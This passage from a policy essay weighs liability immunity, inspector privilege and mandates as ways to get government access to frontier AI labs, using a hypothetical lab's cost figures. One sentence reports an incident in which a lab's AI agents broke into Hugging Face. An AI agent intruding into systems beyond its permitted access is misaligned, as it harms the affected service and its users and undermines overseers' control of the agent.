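But a legislature would struggle to offer that protection in time, because most of the injuries happen before a mass settlement looks likely. It would have to cancel the claims of people already hurt, who would lose up to $4 billion in expected compensation so that officials could inspect a lab.

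The last case assumes that plaintiffs no longer have to prove carelessness and that this triples Alder's chance of losing. If access cost $600 million, Alder would refuse the bargain under the old law but accept it once its expected claims passed $1.2 billion. A serious threat of such a law could have some of the same effect. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier to sue developers and that, on the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks.

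Injured people as a group could receive more under a strict-liability law combined with a bargain than they do now, because Alder would still expect to pay $750 million, compared with $500 million before the law. However, victims of misuse would get nothing, and Alder would be worse off, so it would have strong reason to lobby against the law.

### Inspection records as evidence against the lab

The break-even figures leave out the effect of inspections on other lawsuits. Suppose Alder also expects to pay $2 billion on state and copyright claims. Protection against misuse suits wouldn't cover those claims or the remaining $250 million of injury claims. If inspectors' findings raised the cost of this $2.25 billion of claims by just 11%, the increase would cancel out Alder's gain from the protection.

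A lab's own tests create a similar problem. Red teaming, when done properly, leaves a long written record of messages between testers, descriptions of each step and proposed fixes, according to IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*.

Ramakrishnan argues that tort liability discourages labs from investigating and disclosing risks, because the resulting records help plaintiffs prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have similar reasons to avoid investigating risks, but regulators can order them to test their products or report hazards. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because society depends so heavily on the labs' own staff to find out what their models can do.

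Because victims must prove causation, a lab can face less liability for a more dangerous release. If criminals use a model that runs on Alder's servers, Alder's logs may record what they did. If Alder publishes the model's weights instead, the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminals used. Strict liability would not solve this problem, because the victims would still have to prove causation, and evidence that Alder knew of the danger could still increase the damages.

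A good reply to Ramakrishnan is that a lab also needs records to defend itself. In the Raine case, both sides are relying on the history of the same GPT-4o tests. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. Adam Raine's parents allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

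Ignorance may not protect a lab either. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Kierans and colleagues add that documenting risk management can make systems safer and lower a developer's costs. These arguments are strongest for ordinary dangers that any competent tester would look for. But a lab still has a legal reason not to investigate if it suspects a strange new danger that no rival has reported and no jury would expect it to find.

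### How lawyers can keep test results secret

A lab can already protect some of its testing through attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications with lawyers out of court. In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge in *Mobley v. Workday* extended this privilege to tests for bias in hiring software. Favro explains in *AI Governance* that Workday's lawyers had directed the tests to give legal advice, and that only people who needed the results for that purpose could see them. But in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court refused to protect a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs, which it regarded as a business document.

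This kind of privilege is a poor fit for safety work. To keep it, a lab has to limit who sees the results, and may have to withhold them from the engineers who could fix the problem. Favro warns that a company may lose the privilege if it shares the data more widely, inside or outside the company. Most federal appeals courts also hold that showing privileged material to one government agency waives the privilege against everyone else. If a lab let a government inspector read its lawyers' test results, future plaintiffs could therefore obtain them too.

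The task force's November recommendation does not seem to solve this. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software company Emergent, says the task force urged agencies to set explicit limits on regulatory liability for 12 months, possibly longer. No other known report fully confirms this account. If Alder reported its boiler accident under such a policy, federal agencies might treat it leniently, but the injured neighbour could still demand the report. Californians generally have two years to sue over an injury, so a lawsuit could also come after the leniency ended.

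### A privilege for what inspectors see

A legislature could deal with the evidence problem by stopping plaintiffs from obtaining or using inspectors' notes and findings. It could also let a lab show privileged documents to inspectors without losing the privilege. People injured by the lab's models could still sue the lab and demand its ordinary records.

Other industries have similar rules. Since 2006, a bank has been able to show privileged documents to its federal regulator and still withhold them from everyone else. Families suing over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash's probable cause, but they can use much of the factual evidence that investigators collected. A 2005 law protects reports that hospitals send to patient safety organizations, but patients can still get their medical records.

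The three situations in the table leave out this cost. Suppose inspection records would make all of Alder's remaining claims 10% more expensive. With immunity from misuse suits, Alder would save $250 million and pay an extra $225 million on everything else, so it would come out $25 million ahead. If it instead had a privilege that prevented nine-tenths of the increase, it would pay about $25 million extra on its full $2.5 billion of claims. Alder would be only $50 million better off with immunity than with the privilege, but people injured by misuse could lose up to $250 million.

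A narrow privilege would thus make access more acceptable with a much smaller concession, but it cannot satisfy the participation condition by itself, because it reduces A without adding any benefit for the lab. Delay and the risk of leaks would remain. It would work only for a lab that had another reason to let inspectors in, such as finding flaws before criminals do or keeping officials from blocking a model.

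Victims would still lose some evidence. In the boiler case, the neighbour could get the testers' memo from Alder, but not an inspector's note describing how the manager reacted to it. If an inspector had discovered the flaw and Alder had never written it down, the neighbour might not be able to prove that Alder knew. Whether this is fair depends on whether Alder would have let the inspector in without the privilege. If Alder would have refused, the inspector's evidence would never have existed. Otherwise, the privilege deprives the neighbour of evidence without gaining any extra access.

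Labs could also abuse the rule by moving their own testing into the inspection programme. A legislature could prevent much of this by protecting only material created for the inspection. The US Supreme Court read a similar limit into a road-safety law in 2003, holding that the law protects data compiled for a federal safety programme but not data that an agency originally collected for other purposes. An AI statute could also require labs to keep their usual test records, and could end the privilege if a lab lies to an inspector.

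The hardest question is whether prosecutors and consumer-protection agencies could use the findings. Labs would not want the Federal Trade Commission to see inspectors' notes. But an inspector who found evidence of a crime and could not report it would be worse than no inspector. A reasonable compromise would protect the findings from private plaintiffs and from agencies seeking civil fines for past conduct, but not from prosecutors or officials trying to stop an imminent danger.

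### Is any realistic offer large enough?

Sceptics of the bargain can argue that the covered claims are worth little. If Ball's safe harbor applied to suits already filed, it might save OpenAI about $75 million. OpenAI's revenue is $10 billion a quarter, so a one-week delay affecting a tenth of sales would cost about the same amount.

They can also point to access that labs give without getting anything in return. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share unreleased models with federal testers, sometimes with safety layers weakened or removed, according to Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government*. Anthropic has gone further and begun to host outside evaluators. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, reports that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have Anthropic hardware,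 office space and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

A lab that already hosts METR has less to lose by admitting a similar team of licensed auditors, so A is smaller and a modest reward might be enough, which helps the sceptics' argument. But the government would also learn less that was new, which weakens it.

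The government could still gain more independent auditors. Ramakrishnan notes that leading outside testers depend on the labs' cooperation for access, which gives them a strong reason not to offend the companies. He adds that former lab employees founded and largely staff many of these groups, and may still own shares in their old employers. An auditor whose access came from a statute could be more critical, if the statute also stopped the lab from choosing a friendlier auditor.

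Supporters of the bargain can answer that OpenAI's pending suits are a poor guide to the value of protection. An earlier estimate put the expected cost of mass claims, which are unlikely, at $2 billion, on top of $300 million for existing injury suits. Protection that removed half of both would be worth $1.15 billion, or about what 15 weeks of the same kind of delay would cost OpenAI. Ball thinks certification would also help labs sell to business customers, and that its effect on their reputations might matter more to them than a standard government fine. He would let labs choose between the bargain and ordinary tort law, so their choices would show whether the bargain was attractive.

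It would be a less reliable test of whether the bargain made anyone safer. Labs with many users and lawsuits would have the most reason to join, but their internal models would not necessarily be the most dangerous. Brundage and colleagues point out that some frontier developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not prioritize releasing products. A lab with no customers cannot be sued over customer misuse, so Ball's safe harbor would be worth almost nothing to it. Officials would also have few other ways to learn what such a lab was building.

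### Does protection undo the care it is meant to secure?

The most serious objection to offering labs immunity in exchange for access is that the liability they would escape also gives them a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose Alder could cut its $250 million of expected misuse claims by 30% by spending $60 million on better monitoring. It would save $75 million, more than the monitoring cost. With immunity from those claims, it would save nothing, and would buy the monitoring only if its auditors required it or it had some other reason. Broader immunity would attract more labs, but auditors would have to require more of the precautions that liability would otherwise have encouraged.

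Lawsuits also uncover information. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private plaintiffs have helped start car recalls by investigating defects themselves. The families suing OpenAI have put detailed allegations about rushed testing on the public record. If immunity ended such suits early, the public would lose this source of information, even though the government would learn more through its access to the labs.

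There are two replies. The first is that liability is a weaker safety incentive than this objection assumes, because it also discourages labs from looking for dangers and does little to deter harms larger than a lab's assets. Ramakrishnan describes how it can even make a struggling company more reckless. A lab that has caused a disaster and expects to owe more than it owns may gamble on a risky new model, because success could save it and failure would cost its owners little more. A cap on damages could keep such a lab solvent, so that its owners would still have something to lose.

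The second reply is that a statute can leave much of the deterrence in place. Ball's safe harbor does not cover gross negligence, and a lab that failed its audits would lose its protection. This is a fair answer for conduct that auditors can easily check, such as whether a lab monitors its users. It is less convincing for decisions like whether to release a model that might have a poorly understood flaw, because the lab's own staff could suspect problems that the audit standard does not yet cover. The objection is weak against a narrow evidentiary privilege, because the lab would still pay for the harm it caused.

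### Requiring access without paying for it

A mandate would apply to every large lab, including those that don't fear lawsuits, and would take nothing from injured people. Ramakrishnan now supports one. In 2024 he wrote that it might be too early for detailed AI regulation and that the country should build on tort law instead, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he writes that they are emerging. He wants the law to require labs to investigate their risks, and to let officials or independent firms make sure that they do.

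Even if the law required access, a lab could refuse and pay the fine if that cost less. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine would be at most $365 million a year. If inspections cost Alder two weeks of delay and a 1% chance of a leak, the total would be $435 million, and refusing would be $70 million cheaper. In practice, refusing might be less attractive, because it might also lead to a court order or lost government contracts, and because verifiers who only read records might not cause any delay. Congress could remove the incentive to refuse by setting the fine as a share of revenue, as the European Union does.

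A mandate also applies only to what its wording covers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The voluntary investigations that followed produced useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. The federal government is still building its own reporting system. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for labs to report incidents.

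Labs could challenge a mandate in court. xAI has sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, arguing that the law exposes trade secrets. LawAI contrasts AB 2013 with SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps them out of the state's public reports, though such provisions do not remove every trade-secret concern. On-site inspections raise another problem, because officials generally need a warrant to search a business without its consent unless it belongs to a closely regulated industry, such as mining or gun dealing. A voluntary bargain has the advantage of avoiding that dispute, because the lab would consent to the inspections.

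Ramakrishnan also suggests using liability itself to put pressure on labs. A legislature could impose extra damages on a lab that loses an injury case if the lab had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of danger, or had not made reasonable efforts to discover and disclose the incident. It could also make directors personally liable if a lab without such experts caused a catastrophe.

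If Alder expects to pay $500 million on injury claims and would owe 50% more without independent auditors, hiring them saves it $250 million. A safe harbor that removed half the claims in return for audits would save it the same amount, but injured people would lose up to $250 million. Extra damages are attractive because they leave all of those people's claims intact. However, a lab that is unlikely to be sued would still have little reason to hire auditors, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability could replace direct regulation, especially for harms large enough to bankrupt a lab.

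Extra damages and mandates both need a legislature willing to act against the labs' wishes. A bargain is easier to pass if the labs support it, but they are most likely to support one that gives them generous protection for access they already provide. A mandate with a narrow privilege might face less resistance than a mandate alone, since it would address the labs' reasonable complaint that the government was forcing them to create evidence for plaintiffs.
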